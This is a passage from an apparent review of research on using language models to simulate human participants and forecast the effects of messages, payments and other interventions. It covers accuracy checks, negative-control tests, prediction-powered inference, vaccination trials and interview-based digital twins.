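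When an intervention has no effect, rescaling shrinks a mistaken forecast but doesn't eliminate the error. If the true effect is zero and GPT-4 predicts 8 points, the corrected forecast of 4.5 is closer to the truth but would still lead the agency to print a useless leaflet. The 0.56 factor also comes from one model, prompted in one way, on American survey experiments, so it doesn't apply to language models in general. Spotify's forecasts of headline clicks, for example, were already too small, and shrinking them would have made them worse.

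It is less clear why GPT-4 overestimates the effects of messages. One plausible reason is that a simulated participant's prompt contains little besides the message and the question, so the message is bound to influence the answer. Real participants skim, get distracted, or already know what the message tells them. If this is the main reason, the overestimate should be larger outside surveys, where people can ignore a message completely. An analyst who relied on the raw predictions would then overestimate both the threat from a hostile campaign and the benefit of a good one.

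### Hit rates on published findings

Other researchers have scored models by how many known findings they reproduce. *The AI interviewer* summarises the largest such test in psychology, in which Cui and colleagues repeated 154 experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects (the average effects of single treatments) but only 47% of the interactions, in which a treatment's effect depends on something else, as when a flu message works if it comes from a doctor but not from a celebrity. GPT-4 also distorted the sizes of effects.

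Interactions are harder to predict because each is a difference between two differences. For this one, a model has to get four averages right, for people with and without the message from each of the two speakers. But some of the shortfall may come from the original studies. With the same number of participants, an estimate of such an interaction is about twice as noisy as one of a main effect, so more of the published interactions may have been flukes that no model should reproduce.

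Chen and colleagues had a model choose the true conclusion of economics field experiments from three versions. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. A better comparison would be a forecaster who always chooses the statement that the programme worked as its designers hoped. Published field experiments often report that result, so such a forecaster could score well above 33%. *Simulating Public Opinion* notes that the model's accuracy was very uneven, with worse results for studies on gender and for those outside the West. It puts the number of experiments at 319, while Chen and colleagues' abstract gives 276.

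These experiments had also been published, so GPT-4 may have learned some of the conclusions in training, regardless of which model extracted the material for the prompts. For these reasons, Ashokkumar and colleagues' result is stronger evidence of forecasting ability than either hit rate, although the three results look similar. The experiments in their archive were preregistered and some were unpublished, and they scored the size of each effect as well as its direction.

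### Groups that talk before they decide

In all these tests, the simulated people answered alone. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, let them talk to one another first. They reran three foreign-policy experiments by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and colleagues, each about a known bias:

- Participants choose between responses to an epidemic. The treatment describes the outcomes as lives lost instead of lives saved, which makes people more willing to gamble.
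- Participants judge whether a damaging military incident was deliberate. The treatment changes the number of deaths.
- Participants judge a proposal. The treatment attributes it to an adversary.

In the original study, 760 people decided alone, 406 groups discussed the problem as equals, and in another 365 groups a leader decided after hearing from advisers. Zhu and colleagues simulated each group member with GPT-4o, using a persona from the original survey. The simulated members exchanged messages in rounds, and then each recorded a private decision. The researchers took the median of these as the group's decision when members were equals, and the leader's decision when the group had a leader.

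For people deciding alone, the simulation correctly classified all three effects as positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero. For groups, it got the direction right in five of six comparisons and the three-way classification right in four. Coin tosses would get at least five of six directions right about 11% of the time, so that result alone is weak evidence. When groups of equals discussed the military incident, more deaths made real groups more inclined to see it as deliberate, but had no clear effect on simulated groups. The simulated members kept returning to the phrase "without further information" in the instructions and agreed that they should find out more. In the advised groups, attributing the proposal to an adversary had a clear negative effect in the simulation but no clear effect among people.

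Two features of the experiments made the task easier. Discussion hardly changed the effects in the human data, so a forecaster who ignored discussion and reused the results for individuals would have done about as well. The epidemic problem is also a textbook example of how wording changes choices, and GPT-4o's training text must have contained many accounts of it. Zhu and colleagues' results therefore support using simulated groups to screen treatments, as they suggest, but don't show whether a model could predict when discussion would reverse an effect.

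Zhu and colleagues also tested an alternative to a fixed correction factor. A researcher can run the experiment with a few real people and use them to measure the model's error:

corrected effect = model's effect for everyone + (people's effect in the sample − model's effect in the same sample)

If the model predicts an effect of 8 points overall and 7 points for the people in a pilot, but the pilot measures an effect of 3, the corrected estimate is 8 + 3 − 7 = 4 points. Using a quarter of the human data from the individual experiments, this correction cut the typical error in half, from 0.224 to 0.112 on the outcomes' own scales. But the forecasts were most useful before researchers had any human data, and added very little once they had a decent pilot. In a separate comparison at the same sample size, the best version of the method had an average error of 0.085, compared with 0.086 for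 the human data alone. When the human sample was unrepresentative, adding the model's predictions made the estimate worse on average.

### Have newer models improved?

GPT-4 forecast the results of Lippert and colleagues' experiment far better than GPT-3.5 did. The most direct evidence on the models of 2026 does not show a similarly large improvement over GPT-4.

In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 published experiments with three leading general models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. They compared these with Chiron, their fine-tuned version of the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and with the original Qwen model.

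| | Direction right (42 effects) | Correlation with measured effects (25 effects) | Average error in Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three general models | 79–83% | 0.54–0.70 | 1.25–3.90 |
| Qwen before fine-tuning | 79–83% | 0.54–0.70 | 0.80 |
| Chiron | 90.5% | 0.87 | 0.22 |

For direction and correlation, the ranges cover all four models other than Chiron.

The scores for direction are close to the 76% and 78% that GPT-4 got on other published findings, and the correlations are lower than its 0.85. The lower correlations don't show that forecasting has got worse, because the 25 effects come from only eight studies. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.70 is statistically compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.86. The experiments also came from different journals and covered different subjects from those used to test GPT-4, and Ye and colleagues had the models play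 participants one at a time. The same models might do better if a researcher asked them directly what the experiment would find. However, the experiments had all been published, so recalling the results could have helped the models.

The large errors in the last column measure something different from GPT-4's twofold overestimate. They are errors in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. If a message moves people by 4 points and their answers have a spread of 20, d is 0.2. If a model also predicts 4 points, but its simulated people's answers have a spread of only 5, its d is 0.8, which is four times too large even though the effect in points is exactly right. Ye and colleagues attribute the inflation to the similarity of the simulated answers, which they trace to the training that turns a language model into a helpful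 assistant. In one pair of conditions, each of the three general models gave answers with no variation.

Uniform answers also make almost any difference look statistically significant. Across 53 comparisons, the general models and the original Qwen each correctly identified only 2 to 5 of the cases in which people had shown no significant effect, while Chiron identified 14. The other models still scored higher than Chiron on a common measure of detecting significant effects, because that measure does not count correct predictions of no effect. If a test consists mostly of successful experiments, a model can score well by predicting that every intervention works. This can also inflate any hit rate calculated from published findings.

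Kolluri and colleagues left open whether fine-tuning on people's answers makes predicted effects more accurate, and Chiron's results help answer this. Journals rarely release individual answers, so Ye and colleagues constructed artificial respondents whose answers matched the published averages, spreads and effects of 63 experiments, and trained Chiron on those answers. On 15 held-back experiments, the correlation between predicted and actual effects rose to 0.87, from at most 0.70 before fine-tuning. Chiron correctly predicted the direction of only three to five more of the 42 effects than the other models did, so most of its advantage was in predicting their size. Its average error of 0.22 is still about as large as what psychologists conventionally call a small effect, and many persuasive messages have smaller effects.

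The clearest improvement since GPT-4 came from training a model specifically to forecast experimental results, and general progress in chatbots has not visibly added to it. To find out whether general models have improved, someone would have to test GPT-4 and a current model on the same new experiments with the same prompts. Meanwhile, the ability has become easier to obtain. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that the high correlations also held for prominent open-weight models, and their group hosts a public web demo that forecasts treatment effects on American adults. The demo runs on GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4 to save money, so users shouldn't assume that the published accuracy applies to its forecasts.

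## Testing whether a simulation can be trusted for a new intervention

GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 describes its average record on 70 American survey experiments, but a health agency with a new flu leaflet needs to know whether it can trust one forecast. The leaflet's readers may live in another country, and the agency may be using a different model. The agency also wants readers to get vaccinated, not just say they will. Several checks can identify a forecast that is likely to be wrong. Some need results from people, and others need only a few more runs of the model.

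### Compare effects with effects

The easiest way to check a simulation is to compare its answers with an existing survey. Using this check to trust a simulation for a new intervention assumes that if simulated people answer questions about vaccines much as real people do, they will also respond to a leaflet as real people would. A developer who measures a chatbot's persuasiveness on simulated targets may make the same assumption. Li and Ji tested it using the 62-country climate megastudy. They had three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) simulate every participant from a profile that covered age, education, household possessions and politics. They then scored the same simulated answers twice, once on how well they matched each person's real answers and once on how well they reproduced the effects of the 11 interventions.

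For comparison, they fitted two ordinary regressions, which predict an answer as a weighted sum of a person's characteristics. The average errors, in points on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

| | Error in individual answers | Error in effects |
|---|---|---|
| Two regressions | 23.0–23.7 | 4.3–4.4 |
| Three language models | 24.3–26.1 | 8.7–9.4 |

The language models were only 7% worse than the regressions on answers, but their errors on effects were more than twice as large.

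The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of the human data used to fit the regressions, and how unfavourable the comparison is to the language models depends on which is right. According to the methods section, Li and Ji fitted a separate regression for each condition. The regressions would then have learned from people who had received the interventions, which is impossible for an intervention that nobody has tried. According to a supplementary table, they fitted the regressions to participants from all 12 conditions together, using demographic information. Such a regression makes the same prediction for people with the same demographics whichever message they received, so it in effect predicts that no intervention works. If so, the language models did worse than a prediction of zero effect for every intervention. Under either description, the language models and the regressions were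 nearly equal at predicting answers but very unequal at predicting effects.

Li and Ji compared effects country by country, with only about 80 people per condition in an average country, so sampling noise adds to every error in predicting effects. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect forecaster would miss the measured effects by about 3 points on average, so the regressions' error of 4.3 points is not far from the best achievable.

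People who build simulations often choose the prompt that gives the most realistic answers, because they have no measured effects to compare against. Li and Ji imitated this by comparing several prompts on 5,093 people from the control group. The most realistic prompt showed the model the real answers of six similar people. In the full data, it also gave the smallest errors on answers, but it increased the errors on effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in effects on pro-environmental action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt had the model reason from a person's values to their beliefs, then to their sense of obligation and their answer. This prompt hardly improved realism in the control group, but it reduced the errors on effects in eight of the nine combinations, to between 5.4 and 5.8 points overall.

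Choosing a prompt by realism can still improve predictions of effects. In a second climate experiment, covering 12 countries, the prompt with real answers improved both scores, cutting the error in effects from 26.5 points to 19.3. But the reasoning prompt, the least realistic of the three that Li and Ji compared there, cut it to 4.3. Realism is also a poor guide to where a simulation will predict effects well. Across countries in the main study, the correlation between error in predicted answers and error in predicted effects was 0.10. Only three countries were among both the ten where GPT-4o-mini predicted answers best and the ten where it predicted effects best.

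Even very accurate answers don't guarantee that a simulation can be trusted, because small errors can differ between the groups. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model predicted yes-or-no labels with 90% accuracy. When the researchers used these labels in a regression, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time, instead of 95%.

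Li and Ji tested small, cheap models from 2024 and 2025, without fine-tuning, and larger models may well predict effects better. To find out whether a particular larger model does, an analyst still has to compare its predicted effects with measured ones.

### Separate attitudes from behaviour

The pro-environmental action in the climate megastudy was a web task in which participants could work to have up to eight trees planted. The language models' predictions were off by 8 to 16 points for effects on this task, compared with 3 to 13 points for effects on the two attitudes.

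The people simulated by GPT-4o-mini acted on their beliefs too consistently. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among real participants, but among simulated ones it was 0.39 with the plain prompt, 0.49 with the answers of similar people and 0.75 with the reasoning prompt, even though Li and Ji asked about belief and action separately. With the reasoning prompt, the correlation between effects on belief and effects on action was 0.82, while in real people it was close to zero. A campaign that relied on these forecasts would conclude that the most convincing message is also the one that gets people to act.

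Excess consistency can't be the only problem, though, because the prompt that produced the most of it also gave the most accurate effects. Li and Ji looked for another cause by editing the messages. One of the original messages stated that 99% of expert climate scientists agree that the climate is changing, mainly because of human activity. They made three new versions of it:

- a paraphrase with the same argument
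- a version without the persuasive content, which described the causes as still under study
- a reversed version, which blamed natural cycles

They did the same with two other interventions. If a simulation responds to the argument, its predictions should barely change when the message is paraphrased and should change a lot when the argument is reversed. GPT-4o-mini's predictions broadly followed this pattern for attitudes. Reversing the message about scientists reduced its overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.5 points and of the effect on policy support by 3.7 points. Its predictions for action did not follow the pattern, since removing the persuasive content increased the error by 3.5 points and reversing the argument reduced it by 1.3 points.

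Li and Ji also tried telling the model that behaviour often changes less, or more slowly, than attitudes. The error for action fell by 2.1 points for one intervention, stayed the same for another and rose by 8.1 points for the third. An analyst therefore can't assume that adding such a warning to a prompt will help.

The editing test is useful because it needs no human data. The agency could replace the leaflet's argument with the opposite argument and run the simulation again. If the predicted vaccination rate hardly changes, the forecast deserves little trust. Even if the forecast changes in the right direction, it could still be several times too large, so passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it.

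### Forecasts of two vaccination trials

*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of people's actual behavior, using two COVID-19 trials in which researchers checked vaccinations against official records. In Sweden, researchers had randomly assigned 8,286 adults to a control group or one of five treatments, including a payment of 200 kronor (about $24) for getting vaccinated. In rural Ghana, researchers had randomly assigned whole villages to a placebo video, a video with a health message, or a video offering about $3 or $10 for getting vaccinated.

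Five language models predicted each participant's probability of vaccination from a profile, a description of the study and the treatment. Batistoni and colleagues compared the predictions with results from the 60% of each trial that they had set aside. The table gives the effects in percentage points for the models as their developers released them. The last two columns give the root-mean-square error across all the effects in each trial (five in Sweden and three in Ghana).

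| | Payment, Sweden | Smaller payment, Ghana | RMSE, Sweden | RMSE, Ghana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4.7 | 13.3 | | |
| Forecast of no effect | 0 | 0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | −5.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.4 | 11.2 | 24.7 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7 | −34.9 | 19.1 | 40.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.5 | −39.2 | 23.5 | 44.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.2 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 7.6 |

Qwen3 32B was the best forecaster in the Ghana trial and the worst in the Sweden trial, so a model's success in one did not guarantee success in the other. In both trials, GPT-4o did worse than a forecast of no effect. OLMo 2 7B matched that forecast in Sweden only because it predicted a vaccination rate of about 2% in every group. The predicted vaccination rates themselves were wrong by as much as 75 percentage points.

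Fine-tuning on related research did not fix this. Batistoni and colleagues trained the four open-weight models on 87,680 records from eight other vaccination experiments and six surveys. The models then predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points for the Swedish payment. In three of the four, the treatment's wording accounted for 61% to 72% of the variation in predictions but only 0.2% of the variation in what people did. These models' predictions changed far too much with the text of an intervention, and not in any consistent direction.

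Fine-tuning the models on a pilot, a random fifth of the trial, made the simulations much more convincing. More than 80% of the predicted vaccination rates in Sweden were within sampling error of the real ones. But the models had mostly copied the pilot. In the Swedish pilot, the payment had by chance raised vaccination by only 1.6 points. The models predicted an effect of 1.6 to 2.8 points, while the effect in the rest of the trial was 4.7. In Ghana, the models had learned the names of the pilot villages with high vaccination rates, which was little help in predicting rates in other villages. A simulation trained on a pilot will resemble the pilot's participants whether or not it has learned anything about the intervention.

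GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B may have made accurate forecasts because the trial results were in their training data. GPT-4o put the Swedish payment's effect at 4.2 points, matching the published estimate, and Qwen3 32B came close on all three effects in Ghana. Both models finished training after the trials were published. However, having the results in the training data doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. OLMo 2's training data, which its developers have released, includes the Swedish paper, but neither OLMo model predicted the payment's effect.

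It is easier to rule out a bad forecast with a single trial than to confirm a good one. Sampling noise in the human results alone could produce a root-mean-square error of up to 3.5 points in Sweden and 14.3 in Ghana. The results are precise enough to rule out a forecast of 45 points for the payment, but not to distinguish a model that has learned the effects from one that always predicts zero. A test against one trial should therefore also score a forecast of no effect and, if there was a pilot, the pilot's estimate.

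These results come from two trials in one field, and the version of GPT-4o used dates from May 2024, so the leading models of late 2026 might do better. The results are still a strong reason not to assume that a model that predicts survey experiments well will also predict what people do. The forecasts failed on a cash payment and a few simple nudges, which are among the interventions social scientists have studied most.

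### Look for hidden changes in the prompt

A forecast can also be wrong because the model changes other details along with the treatment, and the simulated people respond to those too. This happened in Gui and Toubia's study of prices. They gave GPT-4o-mini a product's current price and asked it to fill in details that their simulation prompts had left out, including what the customer had paid last time and the price of a competing product. The higher the current price, the higher the model set both of the other prices. In a real experiment, changing today's price can't change what a customer paid last month, but the simulated customers at different prices had different histories.

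Gui and Toubia compared the simulated purchases with a survey of 1,000 Americans, at prices from zero to twice the normal price. Real people were less willing to buy as the price rose. The simulated customers became more willing as the price first rose and less willing only at higher prices, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

They trace the problem to an ambiguity in the prompt. "The product costs $6. Do you buy it?" could be asking either of two things:

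- What do customers do when an experimenter sets the price at $6?
- What do customers do in situations where the price happens to be $6?

The two questions have different answers, so a model that gives one answer to the prompt must be wrong about one of them. Better models won't remove this error as long as the prompt stays ambiguous.

Researchers can look for such changes in their own simulations with a test from Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*. They ask the simulated people about something that the intervention cannot have changed, which statisticians call a negative control outcome. For the flu leaflet, it could be whether the person had a flu jab last winter. Suppose 48% of the simulated people say yes without the leaflet and 60% say yes after reading it. The leaflet can't have changed last winter, so the model must be simulating a different, more vaccine-friendly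 group in the second case. Lin and colleagues measure the difference with the total variation distance:

TVD = ½ × sum over all answers of |share with the intervention − share without it|

Here the distance is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12) = 0.12. With a limited number of simulated answers, chance alone pushes the distance above zero, so a small value is not a concern.

Lin and colleagues found such shifts in most of the models they tested, which included Gemini 3 Flash and several open-weight models. In one experiment, a statement favouring one answer to a political question also changed how simulated people described their party, ideology and other fixed traits. In others, simulated people discussed a book or a film with an assistant that praised or criticised it. More capable models may shift more, because they are better at inferring what kind of person would be in a given conversation. In the film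 experiment, the two smallest and oldest models hardly shifted. But one of them, Gemma-3-4B, shifted the most in the survey experiment, so the pattern is inconsistent.

Choosing a good control question is difficult. A leaflet can't change anyone's race, but race is only weakly related to attitudes to vaccination, so the model could simulate a group much keener on vaccination without changing the answers about race. A question closer to the topic, such as whether someone has been vaccinated before, would detect this better. But real people's answers to it might change too, because some might falsely report a past vaccination after reading a persuasive leaflet.

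Describing the simulated person in more detail leaves the model less to fill in, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Gui and Toubia found that adding demographic details made simulated purchases more realistic. But when they also stated the price of a competing product, simulated buyers of Coca-Cola bought it only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers often don't notice the other price, and mentioning it made it decisive in the simulation. When they expanded the profiles from 14 characteristics to 30 in another test, the errors first fell and then rose. Lin and colleagues found that general details such as income and education sometimes made the hidden shifts larger, while details closely related to the topic usually made them smaller. However, they measured only the shifts, so they didn't test whether the predicted effects came closer to those in people.

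The evidence for revealing the experiment's design is stronger, because Gui and Toubia compared the simulated results with people's choices. Their prompt stated that the researchers had drawn the price at random and that the customer didn't know this. Adding this explanation reduced the average error by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the probability of buying fell from 53 percentage points to 40, which is still very large. Fine-tuning the model on the survey reduced the error to 13 points without the explanation and 11 with it, even for kinds of product not in the training data.

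Hidden changes don't make every simulation inaccurate. The GPT-4 forecasts of the 70 survey experiments were good even though the prompts didn't reveal the design. A short persuasive text may suggest less about the reader's circumstances than a price suggests about a shop. But an analyst can add the explanation and a control question to almost any simulation with little effort, and has no good reason to leave them out.

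### The right direction is not enough

A forecast can pass all these checks and still be wrong about the size of an effect, because the predicted size depends heavily on the model. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) simulated an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines. Some of them also saw a label with an AI system's assessment of each headline. The labels raised the average rating slightly in people and in all three models tested.

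To compare effect sizes, they used partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the labels explain after other factors are set aside. It was about 0.003 in people, 0.002 for GPT-5.2, 0.001 for Google's Gemma 2 9B and 0.168 for Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. The labels shifted people's ratings by roughly a tenth of the spread between ratings, and Llama's by about nine tenths. Some of Llama's larger effect may come from answers that varied too little, as they did among Ye and colleagues' simulated participants. All three models would still have passed a test that checked only the direction of the effect.

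The models also differed in whom the labels affected. Political affiliation made little difference to the labels' effect in people and almost none in GPT-5.2. It made a much larger difference in Gemma, even though Gemma's average effect was the smallest. A campaign that used Gemma to decide which voters to target would have seen political differences that barely exist among real people. GPT-5.2 did well on most of these comparisons, which suggests that stronger models predict people's responses better, although this is one experiment on a familiar topic.

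The experiments used to check a simulation should also include some interventions that didn't work. Hullman and colleagues report that in the replications by Cui and colleagues, language models produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

Even a model that predicts people's choices correctly may arrive at them differently. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. Like people, all 12 chose the expensive product more often when the prompt presented the purchase as a treat instead of a practical necessity. The researchers were testing a theory that people do this because they care less about price and more about quality when treating themselves. In the ten models where they could measure this, only 26% of the combinations of model and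 prompt showed both changes. Chance alone would produce 25% if each change were equally likely to go either way. A model could therefore be wrong about how people respond to a discount on a treat, because that response depends on how much they care about price when treating themselves.

### Combine the model with data from people

Running part of the experiment with people is the most reliable safeguard. Prediction-powered inference is a more general form of the correction that Zhu and colleagues applied to their simulations, in which a small human sample keeps the model's bias out of the result. For an average, Hullman and colleagues give the estimate as:

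estimate = mean(people's answers) − λ × [mean(predictions for those people) − mean(predictions for the larger sample)]

The larger sample consists of other profiles from the same population, with predictions but no human answers. The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight the predictions get.

Suppose 500 people rate their willingness to get a flu jab at 54 on average. The model's predictions for these 500 average 63, and its predictions for 10,000 other profiles average 61. The model is about 9 points too high, but this error affects both of its averages, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The remaining 2-point difference suggests that the 500 are, by chance, about 2 points keener than the population. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 54 − 0.5 × (63 − 61) = 53. To estimate the leaflet's effect, researchers calculate this estimate separately for people who read it and people who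 didn't, then subtract the second from the first.

Researchers choose the λ that makes the estimate most precise. If the predictions are useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is simply the human average. If the simulated sample is very large, the variance, which is the square of the estimate's uncertainty, becomes

variance with predictions = variance without them × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the predictions and individual people's answers. At a correlation of 0.4, the variance falls by 0.4² = 16%. Because variance shrinks in proportion to the number of participants, this is worth 1 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.19 times as many people, or 19% more participants. At a correlation of 0.2 the gain is only 4%, and at 0.6 it is 56%.

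GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 can't be used in this formula because it compares average effects across experiments. Individual answers are much harder to predict, even for a digital twin, and people don't always give the same answer when asked twice. The gains have therefore been modest so far. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas. The combined result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions. In two large social surveys, Krsteski and colleagues gained up to 14%.

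The Swedish vaccination trial shows what produces such gains. Batistoni and colleagues combined the outcomes of 1,657 participants with predictions for the 4,972 in the set-aside sample. Since the second group was only three times as large as the first, the formula for the gain changes slightly:

people's worth of information ÷ people = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.75 × ρ²)

A correlation of 0.4 is now equivalent to adding 14% more participants, instead of 19%. The actual gains were up to 15%, or about 250 extra people. The source of the predictions affected the gain only through the correlation it achieved. A simple regression on four questions about attitudes to vaccination gained 9% to 15%, and came within 3 percentage points of the best language model for every treatment. An agency whose questionnaire included such questions could have gained nearly as much without a language model.

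The gain in precision came from the predicted probabilities, which rank people by how likely they are to get vaccinated. When Batistoni and colleagues replaced each probability with a simulated yes or no, the average gain for the models trained on the pilot fell from 10% to 2%. GPT-4o's predictions improved precision by 6% to 11% even though its predicted vaccination rates were off by 10 to 16 percentage points, because the method corrects errors in the overall level. A gain in precision is therefore not evidence that a model could have forecast the trial without human data.

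For the method to work, the people and the profiles must come from the same population or be reweighted to match, and the model must not have been trained on the answers used to correct it. The human sample must also be large enough to measure the model's errors. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers with a sample that large would be just as happy to use the human data alone. That may well have been the case in Zhu and colleagues' foreign-policy experiments.

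Other mixed designs need no extra sample of profiles. In *Efficient Randomized Experiments Using Foundation Models*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2025) use several language models to predict what each participant would answer with and without the treatment. The researchers combine these predictions with an ordinary regression and give the most weight to the combination with the least uncertainty. The estimate remains valid in large samples even if every model is badly biased, because researchers know each person's probability of being assigned to the treatment. In samples of 75 people taken from real experiments, the method needed up to 20% fewer participants for the same precision.

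van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, derive estimators for such trials that are right on average even in small samples, though any single estimate can still be off. They also provide software for dividing a budget between people and predictions. If predictions add 15% to the value of a human sample, they are worth buying only when they cost less than recruiting 15% more people. Language models will often meet that condition, but a regression on questions that participants have already answered costs almost nothing.

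In Ghana, the predictions produced no gain distinguishable from zero. Whether people got vaccinated depended largely on their village, which the profiles didn't identify. The people whose outcomes Batistoni and colleagues used were also concentrated in 45 of the 182 available villages. The researchers calculated that spreading the same number of people across 134 villages would have reduced the estimate's uncertainty by 31% to 41%. Achieving the same reduction while still sampling whole villages would have required about 2.7 times as many people.

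## Predicting individuals rather than averages

Language models are much worse at predicting how people's reactions to a message differ than at predicting its average effect. The average is all a health agency needs if it sends the same leaflet to every home, but a campaign that wants to send different people different messages has to know how their reactions differ.

### Differences between groups

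The simplest kind of targeting sends one message to women and another to men, or one to Democrats and another to Republicans. This helps only if the groups react differently, which they rarely did in the 70 survey experiments. In the 2024 preprint, Hewitt and colleagues report differences by gender in 6.3% of effects, by ethnicity in 7.2% and by party in 15.4%. Chance alone would produce about 5% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. This is some evidence that Democrats and Republicans react differently to the same message, but very little that men and women do.

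GPT-4 predicted these differences poorly. The raw correlations between predicted and measured differences ranged from about 0 to 0.16, compared with 0.85 for average effects. Noise in the human data explains some of this weakness. In the flu trial with 2,000 people, chance typically shifts the measured effect by about 2 points, but shifts the difference between the effects on two equally large groups by about 4. If the true differences had a spread of only 1 point, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of 1 ÷ √(1² + 4²) ≈ 0.24 with the measured differences. GPT-4's predictions may therefore be better than a correlation of 0.16 suggests, but a campaign would gain little from predicting differences that small.

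GPT-4 predicted the effect within each group better than it predicted differences between groups. According to Bickley, the published study found that GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups and was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. A model can predict effects within groups well without being able to predict how the groups differ. If a message moves Democrats and Republicans by 4 points each, a model that predicts 4 points for everyone is right about both. The Pew Research Center's simulated surveys were especially inaccurate for Republicans, but Pew compared answers rather than effects.

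A campaign might also use a model to estimate what a group thinks and then tailor a message to it. In *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) tested such estimates by comparing three leading models' answers with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for specific groups were less accurate than using the survey's overall average for every group. They were least accurate for disadvantaged groups, including people with little education or low incomes. Smith found that models exaggerated group differences, but shrinking the differences wouldn't be enough to correct the models in Ratto's study, which exaggerated differences on some topics, understated them on others and rarely identified which groups differed most.

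Targeting individuals may still be possible. People within a group can react differently to the same intervention, and a model with enough information about each person might be able to predict those differences.

### What 85% accuracy means

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built simulations of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and their views on social issues. The participants then answered questions from the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers put that person's interview transcript into a language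 model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

The original version of the study, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1000 People* (2024), became known for an accuracy of 85% on the General Social Survey. As Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, this figure is a ratio:

relative accuracy = simulation's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with their own answers two weeks later

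Adjusting for people's inconsistency is reasonable, since no simulation can be expected to match an answer that the person would change within a fortnight. But the adjustment means that the simulation got fewer than 85% of the answers right. The 85% also includes answers that could be predicted without knowing anything about the person, because many questions have one very popular answer.

A revision from late 2026, which uses Claude Opus 5.5 instead of GPT-4o, reports enough figures to separate the two. The middle column of the table below is the same kind of ratio as the 85%. The last column rescales scores so that 0% is the score for always choosing the sample's most common answer and 100% is people's own consistency.

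| | Answers matched | Relative accuracy | Progress from most common answer to own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% | |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

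Always giving the most popular answer could reach a relative accuracy of 75% without any information about individual participants. Demographic facts add almost nothing. The interview adds a good deal, and combining it with survey answers closes two-thirds of the gap between this baseline and participants' consistency with their own earlier answers, so a model given both does learn about a particular person.

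Park and colleagues removed survey questions that duplicated interview questions, but people had still directly answered about one survey question in ten during the interviews, and the answers to about four in ten could be inferred from what they said. Someone who mentions being a full-time student, for example, probably has no supervisor at work. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each two-hour interview transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Accuracy was 68.7% with bullet-point summaries of the interviews, so the model relied almost entirely on the content of people's answers rather than their wording.

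Decision trees, an older statistical method, did about as well as the language model, matching 72.6% of the answers using demographics and other survey answers. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports a similar result for the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large election survey. Gemma3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, predicted individuals' answers about as well as a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Advertisers and campaigns have had such methods for years. The language model's advantage is that it needs no training on other people's answers to the same question, so someone can ask it about an issue that no survey has covered.

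The personal information didn't help predict what people did in five games with money at stake, such as the dictator game, in which a participant decides how much of a sum to give to someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for simulations based on demographics and 0.29 for those based on interviews and surveys combined. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how these turn into behaviour when incentives change. This is a serious limitation for a campaign that wants people to vote, donate or get vaccinated.

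Three of the researchers later co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind, though they designed the study and collected the data before founding it. Outsiders can't build their own simulations from the interviews because the researchers have not released them, partly to protect participants' privacy.

### Twins tested on unfamiliar questions

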